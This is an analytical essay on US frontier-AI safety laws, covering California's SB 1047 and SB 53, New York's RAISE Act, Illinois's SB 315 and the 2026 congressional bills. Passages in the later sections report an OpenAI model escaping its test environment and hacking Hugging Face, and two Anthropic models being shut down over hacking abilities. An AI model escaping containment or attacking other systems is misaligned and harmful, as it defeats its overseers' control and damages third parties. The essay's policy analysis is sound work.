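Publishing a safety framework is the main part of the companies' voluntary policies that American states have made mandatory. California and New York passed laws requiring it in 2025, and Illinois did so in 2026. The three laws share most of their definitions, so their differences are fairly good evidence of what each law's sponsors gave up. But the three cases are not independent, because New York borrowed from California's text and Illinois borrowed from both.

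### SB 1047 before and after Anthropic's letter

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required far more. The early version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as well as models with similar abilities. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. A developer that could rule this out had to certify it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

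A developer that couldn't rule out the danger had to be able to shut the model down and had to give the Division a written safety protocol. The developer could not start training or release the model while an unreasonable risk remained. After harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could ask a court to order a model shut down or deleted. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation.

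In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood. It objected mainly to *pre-harm enforcement*, which lets the state punish inadequate precautions before any harm occurs. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a state agency could easily require the wrong ones. It wanted companies to write and publish their own protocols and be truthful about following them. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic called this liability provision "the core of the proposal".

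Senator Wiener accepted about half of the requests in August. He removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported. He also dropped a rule on uniform prices for computing power. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, instead of providing the "reasonable assurance" required in the July version. Large fines would apply only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat.

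Wiener refused other requests from Anthropic. Anthropic wanted 15 days to report a safety incident, but the bill kept its 72-hour deadline. The whistleblower rules continued to cover contractors, whom Anthropic wanted left out. The attorney general could still ask a court to step in before any harm occurred.

The bill had also grown stronger in two ways since the spring. The early version did not require outside audits, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed at the end of August, required one every year from 2026. It also required companies to publish their protocols, with secrets removed. Anthropic had asked for publication to replace filing with the state, so the duty to publish, which all three states later made law, came partly from a company that was trying to soften the bill.

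These changes won Wiener some support. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this and did not ask him to sign. In Congress, House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who had already objected to the bill, acknowledged the amendments in a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly but still saw "substantial problems".

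### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill selected models. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic uses, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting.

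Hardly any of this concerned the concessions Wiener had made in August. The bill would have failed Newsom's test with or without the perjury clause. Newsom also wanted rules that could keep up with the technology, although SB 1047 already required a state agency to update the computing threshold every year from 2027.

A year later Newsom signed a law that again selected models by computing power, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Perhaps a crude threshold bothered him less when the duties attached to it were light, or perhaps it had never been his main reason for the veto. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 opponents on the industry side who had pressed their case in Sacramento. The August concessions won a lukewarm letter from one company but did not win Newsom's signature. Soares thought the bill too timid from the start, but Newsom would have had to sign a bolder one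 too.

### "Trust, but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend something better. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group. Their final report, published on June 17, 2025, recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others can check those disclosures. It did not endorse any bill. The group favored assessments by outsiders and legal protection for any employee, contractor or third party who reported a danger.

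Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, about whistleblowers and a public computing center. In July he expanded it to follow the report, according to his statement *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Large developers would have to publish a safety protocol, whose standards they could choose themselves, and a report on each new model. They would also have to tell the attorney general about serious incidents within 15 days.

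The new version had no shutdown requirement, no ban on risky releases and no new liability. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* covered the last omission under its own heading, "No Liability". Wiener had now adopted most of what Anthropic requested in 2024, including the 15 days, but had left out the liability that Anthropic offered in return, so his first 2025 proposal was weaker on liability than Anthropic's proposal the year before.

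The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then made the bill somewhat stronger, and its *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the amendments. Companies would need yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow. They would have 24 hours to report an incident that posed an imminent threat. They would also have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but they would not need that ability.

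The bill lost most of its remaining force in early September, as the session ended. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the late changes removed the audits, cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited the new whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Companies no longer had to report the theft of a model's weights unless somebody had been physically hurt. But the changes broadened the definition of a catastrophe, lowering the threshold from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

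Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praising it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

Wiener told a committee that month that SB 53 was a "light touch" bill, the same phrase he had used about SB 1047. This is about as good a test of middle positioning as politics provides, because the author, governor and label were the same but the bills were very different. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the more extensive bill, and signed SB 53. The content of the bills seems to have influenced him much more than the label, if the label influenced him at all.

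### What the late changes cost

Several early supporters of SB 53 were unhappy with the result. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball", because she would have to show that a danger could cause enormous damage. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers in the technology industry, also regretted the narrower definition.

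The damage is real but limited, because California already had a general whistleblower law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, that law protects employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities or a superior. If an engineer on a chatbot's billing team discovers that her company skipped a safety test it had publicly promised to run, the older law should protect her when she tells the attorney general, because skipping the test would probably violate SB 53. But if the company ran every test it had promised and she notices that the tests miss an obvious danger, neither law helps her much, because the company may have broken no law and she has no safety role.

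The change to incident reports is harder to defend. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that September that someone who steals a model and fully controls it can train away its safeguards. Under the final law, a foreign government could steal a company's best model, and the company would not have to report it to California until somebody got hurt.

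AI companies asked for some of these changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another sponsor, said they had pressed Wiener's office about trade secrets and bad publicity. Gandhi defended the narrower whistleblower protections as a fair balance. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments, and his office would not name the people involved.

These concessions were requested, but it remains unclear whether the bill needed them to win Newsom's signature. His own experts had recommended outside assessments and broad protection for whistleblowers, so vetoing a bill for including them would have been awkward. He might have done so anyway, since companies were objecting and he had vetoed a Wiener bill before. But many versions were possible between the bill he rejected and the one he signed, and nobody found out whether he would have accepted SB 53 with audits or with Anthropic's liability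 clause.

### New York borrows California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. The bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Wiener was giving up the same demand in California that summer.

A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it, then sign it and have the legislature pass the agreed amendments. That gives Governor Kathy Hochul more influence than Newsom had over SB 1047, which he could only sign or veto. Leading the Future and OpenAI lobbied her to align RAISE with SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Her first draft reportedly replaced the whole bill with California's text, nearly word for word.

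The bill's sponsors resisted and saved part of it. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, and the final amendments on March 27, 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that the law kept its 72-hour deadline for incidents but had lower fines, and lacked the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The final law also dropped the ban on risky releases. Hochul explained the changes by saying that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

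Unlike California, New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write and enforce further rules for AI developers. This is close to what Levin hoped for from a ratchet, because later officials can tighten the rules without a new law.

New York may have lost little protection by dropping the whistleblower clause. Its law already protects employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, and the Institute for Law & AI considers that law broader than California's general one. The engineer who noticed the inadequate tests might be safer in New York than in California, even though California has a special clause for AI workers and New York doesn't.

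SB 53 gave Hochul a ready-made, milder text to propose in place of New York's stronger bill, which SB 53's supporters may not have wanted. Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, MultiState (2025) welcomed the prospect that Hochul would match the two laws, because this would answer the industry's complaint about a "patchwork" of state rules. But matching them meant weakening New York's bill. Without SB 53, Hochul might have accepted more of the original bill, or she might have vetoed it, as Newsom did with SB 1047.

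### Illinois puts the audits back

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law follows the California and New York model but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028, two years before the ones California's legislature considered and dropped would have begun. The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

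These audits are weaker than the ones SB 1047 would have required in California. Auditors there would have checked whether a company was taking reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and whether it had released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Illinois has no such rules. Its auditors can find that a company broke its own safety framework, but a company with a weak framework can pass by following it.

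Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law also overrides local AI rules, so Chicago can't add to the state's requirements the way Cambridge added to the federal rules on recombinant DNA.

| Demand | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 (California), 2025 | RAISE (New York), final text 2026 | SB 315 (Illinois), 2026 |
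|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown ability | Required unless the developer certifies the model as safe | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Voluntary | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Liability for harm | State can seek damages for victims | State can seek damages; duty of reasonable care | Fines only | Fines only | Fines only |
| Enforcement before harm | No training or release at unreasonable risk | No release at unreasonable risk; court orders | Only for breaking disclosure and reporting rules | Mainly for breaking disclosure and reporting rules | Mainly for breaking disclosure, reporting and audit rules |
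| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | Required |
| Whistleblowers | Employees | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees in safety roles, plus existing law | Existing law only | Added duties on internal reporting |
| Published frameworks | Sent to the state | Published | Published | Published | Published |
| Largest fine | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | Lower than in the 2025 bill | $1 million, then $3 million |

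If a company had spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model, SB 1047 as passed would have allowed a first fine of $100 million, a hundred times California's current maximum. The current fine is easier to impose, because California can impose it for a false statement or a missing report, while SB 1047's fine required actual harm or an imminent threat.

### A signed law and a vetoed one

SB 1047 contained all eight demands, but it was vetoed, so none of them took effect. This is the basic defense of the later laws, and it is a strong one. MultiState called SB 53 "a small step" that gave policymakers a foundation to build on, and Illinois built on it within ten months. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which California supplied the disclosure rules, New York an oversight office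 and Illinois the audits. Dougherty (2026) reported that legislators estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. A company is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state, so Illinois's auditors may in practice be checking the one it uses everywhere.

So requirements did ratchet up, but from one state to the next. In November 2025 Wiener said he had no plans to update SB 53, and California's law still lacks the audits the state dropped. The near-unanimous votes in Illinois suggest that California could have kept them, but they don't prove it, because Illinois had less to lose. Newsom had written in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

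The failed bill probably helped too. Newsom wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about the dangers of AI, and when he vetoed it, he appointed the experts whose report became the basis for SB 53. Still, Wiener might have gotten SB 53 without first asking for so much more.

In its second letter in 2024, Anthropic complained that some companies had no safety policy and that nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have a policy and forbids them to mislead the public about it, but it doesn't stop them from weakening it. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law required only that the company publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

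There has been little time for enforcement. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so in 2026 only California's attorney general could act under any of the three. The public will also find it hard to follow what companies tell California, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. These modest gains could disappear if Congress overrides state AI laws.

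### Eight million dollars against Alex Bores

Industry opposition faded only partly as the bills became more moderate. Anthropic, which had declined to support SB 1047, endorsed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53 only "unless amended". Other opponents kept objecting but changed their arguments. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that complaints about liability in 2024 had given way to complaints about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put RAISE on a list of the ten worst kinds of state AI policy even after Hochul had signed it.

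Bores tested the idea more directly in 2026, when he ran for Congress in Manhattan, promising to regulate AI nationally as he had in New York. Leading the Future campaigned against him even though its backers had helped weaken RAISE. Before the Democratic primary on June 23, Newsday (2026) reported that the group had spent more than $7 million on advertisements against him. Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI.

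Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, with 35 percent of the vote to Lasher's 39 percent, according to City & State (2026). The next candidate won 11 percent.

| Spending in the race | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future, against Bores | $8.15 million |
| Groups with ties to Anthropic, for Bores | $19.26 million |
| Group backed by Michael Bloomberg, for Lasher | $10 million |

The first two figures come from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, and the third from NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Spending against Bores and for Lasher totaled about $18 million, slightly less than Bores's allies spent. Lasher also had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, so it is hard to tell what effect the advertisements had. Lasher had co-sponsored RAISE, so voters did not choose an opponent of AI regulation. That is one reason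 why Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) rejected the idea that AI money had simply bought the result.

The attack shows that softening a law doesn't always protect its author. Leading the Future may have been punishing Bores for the stronger bill he first passed, or trying to keep him from writing a federal one, but either way the amendments didn't satisfy it. Someone who gives up a safety demand to avoid attack should probably expect the attack advertisements anyway.

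Leicht's *Failing the Future*, written before the vote, argued that the campaign was a mistake for the industry too. It said that attacking Bores, who wrote a "moderate safety law", had raised his profile and brought him donations. A group that wants to frighten politicians needs defeats that it clearly caused, and Leicht predicted that if Bores lost, people would still argue about why. Moderate politicians might conclude that a fight with the industry brings free publicity and money from the other side.

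The national figures give politicians little reason to panic. By late June, groups on both sides had spent more than $50 million on 35 elections, nearly $28 million of it from groups that favor safety rules. Fortune (2026) found that AI companies had gotten very little in return. Bores's warning about deterrence also did not come true in Illinois. The Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against it in late May, while the advertisements were running in New York, and Pritzker signed it thirteen days after Bores lost.

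## The AI bills before Congress in 2026

Congress could override all three states' laws with a single act. Republicans tried in 2025 with the ten-year moratorium, but the Senate struck it from their budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and funding cuts over their AI rules, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025). A president can't repeal state laws, so preemption still needed an act of Congress.

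In June 2026 the leading federal proposal on frontier AI would have overridden many state laws. By December 4 there were three leading bills, all of which would leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". None of these bills is law, so the shift is only in what members of Congress propose.

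### From the June draft to the September talks

| Date in 2026 | Event | Treatment of state laws |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Overrides laws on AI model development for three years |
| July | OpenAI model breaks into Hugging Face | None |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act introduced | Bars new state duties on catastrophic risk, with no end date |
| Mid-September | Senate leaders negotiate a bill; Sanders, Hawley and Kennedy promote their own | Senate leaders' bill would override them |
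| September 16 | Coalition letter to the Senate | Demands that stronger laws survive |
| Early October | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs preview a bill | Both object to preemption |
| October 16 | Politico publishes Anthropic's draft bill | Overrides laws on frontier AI |
| November | Democrats win control of Congress | None |
| November 19 | Outline of the SAFE AI Act | Stronger laws survive |
| By December 4 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI draft | Stronger laws survive |

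The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wanted to enlarge the federal AI testing center, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would preempt some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the preemption covers state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year.

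House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (Roll Call story, copy on ArcaMax). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI but thought its preemption made it worse than no law.

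Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting comments. On July 23 they introduced the part about frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan's office pointed out in a statement on Capitol Releases that they had narrowed the preemption, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the preemption no longer expired. If the June draft had become law in 2026, a state could have passed new rules on frontier AI in 2029, but under the July bill it might never have been able to. People who cared mainly about catastrophic risk could reasonably have preferred the June version.

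The July bill did contain a strong federal power, which had seemed politically out of reach as recently as June. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to a federal court. Disobeying the order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

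Also in July, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Lawmakers have cited this incident more than any other. In a statement from Lieu's office, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, gave it as a reason for their bill to require a shutdown mechanism in AI systems. Their other reason was that the Commerce Department had needed to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The FRONTIER Act's basic design can't be a response to the break-in, because most of it came from a draft published in June.

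By mid-September, John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state laws. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

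Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce one requiring a kill switch. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on a third bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

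Senators of both parties expected nothing to pass soon. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as quoted by Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*. (An AI hacking another company in July had evidently not been enough of one.)

### A coalition that stated its minimum

On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about the bill under negotiation. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they made three demands:

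- The government, not the companies, must set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluation of advanced models must be mandatory.
- Federal law must set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

The signatories included Consumer Reports, the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. They called their demands "the minimum threshold" for a federal law and warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

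This is a kind of middle position, because people with very different worries could all support it. In 2024, Arnold and Toner had recommended looking for such common ground. But these groups stated the least they would accept, whereas campaigners who claim the middle usually describe how little they are asking for. Stating a minimum makes later concessions easier to spot. If a senator offered the groups an audit requirement in exchange for preemption, she and everyone else would know that the offer was less than they had asked for.

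The letter also counts against Leicht's view that a wide coalition is partly a sign of modest demands, because government standards for frontier models go well beyond anything in the California, New York or Illinois laws. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, endorsed the FRONTIER Act in August despite its preemption, but a month later it signed a letter opposing that trade. It may have changed its mind, or it may have found the bill acceptable but still wanted a better one.

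The signatories still blurred some disagreements. They agreed that the government should set standards but didn't say what the standards should require. Bourgon's institute would probably want far stricter ones than a consumer group would, but they can postpone that argument until an agency starts writing the rules. Signing was also easy for all of them, since none was an AI company that would have to obey the rules or a senator who would have to vote for them.

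### Anthropic's draft, clause by clause

A month later Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework the company had promoted since June and that "these are sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Many safety advocates disagreed that the policies were sensible.

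Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically check companies and their models. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. But in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) pointed out that evaluators would certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act set requirements for them. Bullock expected auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

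Supporters of the FRONTIER Act also wanted evaluators to compete. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that endorsed the act, praised "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement on Capitol Releases, but he wanted the verifiers to be accountable for real-world results. Competition could improve audits if evaluators lost their licenses for missing obvious dangers, but without licenses, companies would have a strong incentive to hire the least thorough evaluator.

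**The threshold for blocking.** The government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and California both used the same numbers to define catastrophic risk, so the numbers weren't a concession.

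The court-order procedure was a retreat. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court and make its own case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a released model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The evaluator has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which then has to prepare a case and persuade a judge. Unless the judge acts very quickly, the public can keep using the model while the case is pending. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would issue an order before the case was argued.

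Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving the model available might harm anyone. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the Commerce Department would have to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage to win. The bigger problem seems to be that a judge with no technical staff would have to decide that question from scratch.

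**Other officials.** Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* that no other agency or official could suspend a model. A similar clause in the FRONTIER Act made the Secretary's order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

Anthropic had a reason to want limits on official discretion, because the government had already used an export law to shut down two of its models. Mowshowitz thought fear of that discretion explained the whole draft, writing that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about rules for everyone. But a company can reasonably fear both arbitrary officials and dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's hearing and appeal would also have protected Anthropic from arbitrary officials, without making the government wait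 for a judge.

**State laws.** Anthropic's draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but not those on child safety and civil rights. The FRONTIER Act was similar in these respects, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law.

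**Later changes.** The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or decided what counts as a safe model. With preemption as well, states would have had almost no room to tighten the rules one after another, as they had from California to Illinois. Strengthening the rules would have required another act of Congress.

**Security and containment.** Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on how companies protect their models, what happens when a model escapes its developer's control, and the risks of automating AI research. After July, these were not remote concerns. The draft therefore addressed some dangers that the FRONTIER Act had handled poorly, but it gave the government less power to act on them.

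Amodei's June proposal had made stronger demands that testers be qualified and that the government itself be able to block a release. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

The draft doesn't seem to have pulled Congress toward a milder bill, at least by early December. Its main visible effect was on Anthropic. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the company was on the defensive.

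### Three bills in December

The three leading bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who sets safety standards | Who tests models | Who can block a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers, in their own frameworks | Outside evaluators who meet federal requirements | Commerce Secretary, followed by a hearing | Overridden on catastrophic risk |
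| Anthropic's draft, October | Developers | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | A court, at the Commerce Department's request | Overridden on frontier AI |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standards | Independent organizations under the new regulator's system | The government | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | The government, through licensing | Independent organizations under the new regulator's system | The government, by refusing approval | Kept |
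| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Kept |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In Levin's ratchet, a demand like licensing was supposed to come only after years of smaller wins. By December it was less unusual because, as Hashim and colleagues wrote, the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

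The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The government could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which is the closest any of the three bills comes to a pause.

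The bill would also take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin 18 months after passage, which means July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

The SAFE AI Act meets all three demands in the September letter, if government evaluators count as independent. The MONITOR Act comes close. The revised FRONTIER Act still lacks binding standards, but it has dropped the preemption that the signatories opposed. Trahan gained that change but no longer has Obernolte as a formal partner, although the two are still talking. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

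### Why the new bills leave state laws alone

Much of the apparent change comes from different people writing the leading bills. Cantwell had already helped defeat the moratorium in 2025. Beyer and Jacobs told a conference around the start of October that they disliked the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws. Trahan is the only sponsor who clearly moved from a bill that would override state laws to one that wouldn't, and she did so after mid-October. The Senate negotiators were still planning to override state laws in September.

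The summer's incidents explain a good deal of the bills' strength. Rep. Sara Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" in her office's announcement of the SAFE AI outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), where Beyer also cited recent incidents. Schiff had written about rogue AI agents in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Politicians like to cite dramatic events to justify what they already wanted to do, but these incidents match the powers in the bills unusually well.

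They do much less to explain how the bills treat state laws. House Democrats rejected the June draft before the break-in, and Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar kept preemption after it. After the same incident, one lawmaker may also conclude that states need every power they have, and another that the country needs one strong rule instead of fifty. Scott Peters, a Democrat who cosponsored the July bill, praised its uniform standards in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office.

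The elections are a better explanation for Trahan's change. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in early October, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, that many Democrats considered her bill a nonstarter because of preemption, and that party leaders resented that she had bypassed them. They feared that Republicans would push a bill through before January. Once Democrats had won, they could wait, because state laws stay in force if Congress passes nothing.

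Romer and Rosenthal's point about the fallback, the policy that remains if no bill passes, applies here. Companies that want one national rule need a federal law to get it, while Democrats who like the state laws keep them if Congress does nothing. Illinois had improved that fallback for Democrats in July by requiring audits. In that sense, the moderates who passed the state laws helped Democrats in Congress ask for more.

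The elections can't have caused the earlier objections, though Democrats may have hardened their position in September because forecasts already favored them. The elections also don't explain why Maloy, a Republican, said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states". A conservative can defend state laws out of a general belief in states' rights, without any special fear of AI.

Sanders's proposed ban is the weakest explanation for this change. It might make licensing look mild, as Simonovits's experiments would suggest, but it is hard to see why it would increase support for state laws. Hashim and Irwin thought the ban was gaining support, but that doesn't show that it moved votes toward anything else.

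The SAFE AI Act's power to limit how fast capabilities grow is a better case for radical influence, but Sanders was not the only possible influence on it. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the government to help develop ways to pace AI research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presented another bill, to monitor self-improving AI, as a direct response to them. In September, Amodei and Altman called for slower development in the same few days that Sanders was promoting his ban. We can't tell from the dates which of these influenced the Act, and a lawmaker who heard all of them might not know either.

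Patient moderates can claim more credit for the bills' structure than for the change on state laws. By July, Obernolte and Trahan had put a federal regulator, outside audits and a blocking power in a bipartisan bill, and all three December bills contain similar provisions. Their weeks of consultation also narrowed the preemption of state laws somewhat. But most of the pressure to remove it came from people who refused the bargain, including House Democrats in June and the coalition in September. Few of them were radicals. They resembled Glantz, who welcomed small steps on tobacco as long as the industry got nothing in return.

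Sponsors have lost little so far by refusing to include preemption, because their bills have not yet needed votes. Democrats will control which bills Congress considers from January, but they will still need some Republican votes to pass one. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, said in October that there would be no compromise unless Cantwell got "serious about preemption". If Republicans hold to that, sponsors will have to choose between keeping the state laws and passing a federal one, and they may give up the December bills' protection for state laws in exchange for Republican votes.
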